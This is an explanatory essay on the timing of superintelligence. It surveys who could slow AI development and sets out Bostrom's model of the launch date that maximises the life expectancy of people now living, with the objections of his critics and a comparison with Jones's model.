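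The think tank IFP recommends that American officials use their existing talks with China to agree on guidelines and prepare verification measures. This preparation could shorten the time between a decision to slow down and a slowdown that both sides trusted, though it wouldn't delay anything by itself.

### Support for slowing down

Many people who could slow AI down say they want to. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, and the heads of other leading AI companies agreed within hours, according to the New York Times report *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). METR has since estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*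 (2026) accused the company of speeding up instead. A company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely call for a general slowdown while still speeding up.

AI researchers seem to favour a slower pace too. More than half of those surveyed this autumn supported slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). "Slowing or stopping" could mean anything from a few extra weeks of testing to a permanent ban, so the result doesn't show majority support for any particular measure. In an earlier survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Those who thought general AI was inevitable were more likely to favour speed, which fits the historians' warning that a belief in inevitability can be self-fulfilling.

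Public support for slowing or stopping AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In February 2026, 63% of American adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop some development and permanently ban superintelligence, had the support of 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters when the polling firm Data for Progress described it to them. Voters may well support a halt that comes with a promise of safety rules but reject one described only as a halt.

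Foreign policy experts doubt that governments will turn such opinions into effective rules. CFR, an American think tank, surveyed 350 of them about the world in 2035. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI.

### Who could move it by months, and who by years

The effects in the table are rough estimates for a milestone that would otherwise arrive in the next few years. The figures for the United States alone and for the United States with China come from the AI Futures Project, and the others are cruder judgements.

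| Who | What they could do | Effect on the date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One leading company | Stop training new models | A few months later |
| The US government alone | Halt or slow American companies | Up to about a year later |
| China alone | Halt Chinese companies | Little change while American companies lead |
| Taiwan or the Netherlands | Cut off advanced chips or the machines that make them | Perhaps a year or more later |
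| The United States and China together | Restrict both chips and research | Years later, possibly decades |
| Governments and large investors | Pay for more chips, power and data centres | Perhaps months earlier |
| One AI researcher | Leave the field or join it | Hours later or earlier |

Extra money could bring the date forward only modestly because so much is already going into AI. Moving the 2,000-hour date forward by 11 months would require doubling the pace of progress, which Cotra estimates would take about ten times as much research labour. No government could hire that many qualified people, so the extra labour would have to come from AI itself to arrive in time.

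The last row uses the earlier figure of about nine hours for one researcher in a field of 10,000. A person can have far more influence through politics. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that the industry hadn't absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of what it was doing. Dozens of politicians around the world then called for new safety rules, according to *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026). Amodei's essay followed within days. He might have published it anyway, and none of this has delayed anything yet, but the resignation clearly got more attention than the loss of one person's research would have.

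Someone outside the industry has a small chance of contributing to a large change. Ten years is about 88,000 hours, so a person who raises the probability of a ten-year delay by one in a million delays the expected date by about five minutes. One who raises it by one in ten thousand delays it by about nine hours, as much as the researcher who quits. Most voters, donors and campaigners are probably nearer the first figure, or below it. An engineer who worked out a reliable way to check what a foreign data centre was doing might add much more than nine hours, since governments are unlikely to sign a long agreement that they can't verify.

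## Which date would people now living choose?

Delaying superintelligence would give researchers longer to make it safe. But about 170,000 people die every day, and an earlier superintelligence might have cured some of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these effects to calculate which launch date would maximize the life expectancy of people alive today.

He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die during the operation, but without it the disease will kill them. He thinks this fits better than the common comparison with Russian roulette, where anyone who refuses to play is safe. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

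### Now or never

Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x < 1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%$$

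If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the 1,400 years would drop to 60 and the threshold would fall to 33%. A threshold as high as 97% therefore depends on a cure for ageing, but the threshold stays high even if the cure is unlikely. With a one-in-ten chance of the cure and 20 extra years otherwise, the average is 194 years and the threshold is 79%. Most of that average comes from a small chance of an enormous gain, which is a reason to be suspicious of the calculation.

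### What a year of waiting costs

The choice isn't really between now and never, because safety research could lower the risk while people wait. Let $m_0 = 1/40$ be the yearly death rate before the launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ the rate after it. Let $p_0$ be the risk of a launch today and $r$ the rate at which that risk falls. For a launch after $t$ years, expected remaining life is

$$E(t) = \frac{1-e^{-m_0 t}}{m_0} + e^{-m_0 t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

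The first term covers the years before the launch. The second covers the years after it, for people who survive both the wait and the launch. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of risk at which to launch:

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

Without safety progress, $r$ is zero and $p^*$ is 97%, as before. The table shows how long to wait for each of three starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
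| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The waits match those in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except that the paper misprints the 31 years as 14.3. A reader of the online version discovered the error by recoding the model.

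Suppose the launch carries a 20% risk of death, and that risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. But the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. Because that person had only an 80% chance of surviving the launch, the wait also reduces their overall chance of survival by about two points. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

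Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, a year of waiting adds almost no safety, so people might as well launch while they are still alive to benefit. When it is very fast, the safety work is soon finished. Waits of more than a decade appear only when the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly or moderately.

### Discounting and caution

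The calculations so far give a year of life in the year 3000 the same weight as a year of life now. With a 3% discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. The 40 years then count as about 18 years, the 1,400 years count as about 33, and the now-or-never threshold drops from 97% to 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If it falls by 10% a year instead, the best wait grows only from 9.4 years to 11.3.

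Bostrom also finds that the 29-year wait would disappear again if life after the launch were twice as good, because an impatient person also dislikes putting off the better life. He then allows for caution, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Caution lengthens the waits somewhat, but if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, cautious people would still launch at a risk of about 21%.

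### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom bases his practical advice on a model that splits the wait into two phases. In the first, developers can't yet build superintelligence, so safety researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, developers have built it but haven't released it widely. He expects safety research to go much faster at the start of the second phase, because researchers can test the system itself and use it to help with their work.

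In one of his scenarios, the first phase, before the system exists, lasts five years by default and lowers the risk by 5% a year. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and then slowly. At those rates, the first five years remove 23% of the risk, and the next 16 months remove 48% of what is left. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan is to skip the first phase, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months. He sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under this plan, the launch comes 3.7 years earlier than it would with the default first phase and no pause.

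This result depends on the burst of safety progress, and the figures for it are assumptions. If studying the real system were no more useful than studying its predecessors, the case for rushing towards it would be much weaker. He doubts that anyone can shorten the first phase much, because technical difficulty and competition largely determine its length. He thinks company leaders and governments may have more control over the pause.

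### The people the calculation leaves out

A superintelligence that killed everyone would also prevent every later generation from existing. Bostrom is well known for arguing in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely, so the new paper surprised many of his readers.

Counting future generations changes the answer greatly. If the aim is to maximise the chance that humanity survives, regardless of who is alive, the only drawback of waiting is the yearly chance $h$ that something else wipes humanity out, and the launch should wait until its risk falls to $h/(h+r)$. An earlier timing model by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, used a conference survey in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%, including 5 points from AI. Spreading the other 14 points over 85 years gives a little under 0.2% a year. With a launch risk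 of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is then about 24 years instead of eight months. The survey figures are guesses, but $h$ would have to be about 2.4% a year, roughly fourteen times as high, to bring the wait back to eight months.

Bostrom replied to critics that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one of the views represented in a "moral parliament" and thinks it useful to work out what it implies. He also argued that governments behave more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. A critic answered that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if people now living stayed happy.

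Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation is too narrow even for people now living, because besides long, pleasant lives they want their children to do well and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He left the wish for humanity to continue for another paper.

A fairly weak wish to help future generations is enough to change the date. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for this purpose. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. People would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

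### The arithmetic of killing 97%

Another reader focused on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could instead represent the expected share of humanity that dies. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years. The simple model would favour that launch, because the average without it is 40. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, a 97% chance of killing everybody is worse, because it would probably leave nobody to rebuild.

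Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only what raises life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models allow for caution. He added that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance isn't, even if the numbers match. He also said that many people object to such unequal outcomes.

These replies deal with the 97% figure better than with the objection behind it. The reader pointed out that people also launch at high risk in the models that allow waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, they launch when it is still 32%. Killing a third of humanity to lengthen everyone else's lives would be monstrous too. A longer average life evidently isn't enough to justify a launch, and the models measure little else.

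### Häggström's fear

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, responding to the paper in *Full speed ahead!*, worries less about its equations than about who will read them. He writes that the thought of the paper reaching policymakers "gives me nightmares", and he fears it will encourage Dario Amodei in particular to press ahead. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and he calls the paper's failure to mention consent elitist.

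The paper states that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström regards this disclaimer as a way of avoiding responsibility for the conclusion. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and the slogan without the qualifications, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. On consent, Bostrom pointed out that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a surgeon operates on one patient at a time, and each can refuse, whereas a launch would put everyone at risk, including those who refused.

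### Choosing when to stop

The economist Charles Jones asks a different question about timing in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise total welfare chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year.

If running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the total risk is 10% over ten years and 33% over forty. How much risk is worth accepting depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. The planner runs the AI for longer if a second doubling of income matters almost as much as the first, but stops early if it hardly matters, because people who are already rich would then be risking their lives for little gain. The planner accepts far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates, since extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way as extra spending.

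In Bostrom's model, people face the danger once, at the launch, and can reduce it by waiting. In Jones's model, the danger lasts as long as the AI runs, and people can limit it only by switching the AI off. Jones's model suits risks that continue after release, such as misuse, but it assumes that people could still switch the system off, which might not be possible with a superintelligence. In both models, people are willing to accept a large risk mostly because they hope to live longer.

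### Who holds the knob

These calculations treat the date as if one person could set it. Bostrom acknowledges that he has written "as if the world had a knob for different dates", when nobody has full control and people want different things. For example, by his formula, if the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left nearly thirteen years.

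A company acting alone with a six-month lead over its rivals can gain at most six months of safety work before somebody else launches. If that work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, a 50% risk falls only to 47%. If the company already has the finished system and the burst of safety progress does happen, the same six months would lower the risk to about 33%. Bostrom therefore finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, though he notes that leads are currently only a few months.

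The models take the risk as an input, but nobody knows what it is. In one version, Bostrom has the chooser start with no idea which of seven values from 1% to 99% is right, and learn from safety tests. The best plan then sets no fixed date, and the chooser launches sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. In the scenario with the five-year first phase, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. But the tests he describes can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, and in the basic model that difference can determine whether it is better to launch or wait. The tests also help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

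The advice to hurry first and pause later is especially sensitive to whether the pause happens. In the five-year scenario, with a starting risk of 50%, hurrying and then pausing lowers the risk to 26%. If developers hurried and competition then prevented the pause, they would launch at a risk of 50%, compared with 39% if they had neither hurried nor paused. A pause can also last too long. Bostrom imagines a single body with wide discretion over the launch, whose members are always healthy and not very old. Each generation of members would have decades left to live and good reason to wait, so the launch might never happen.
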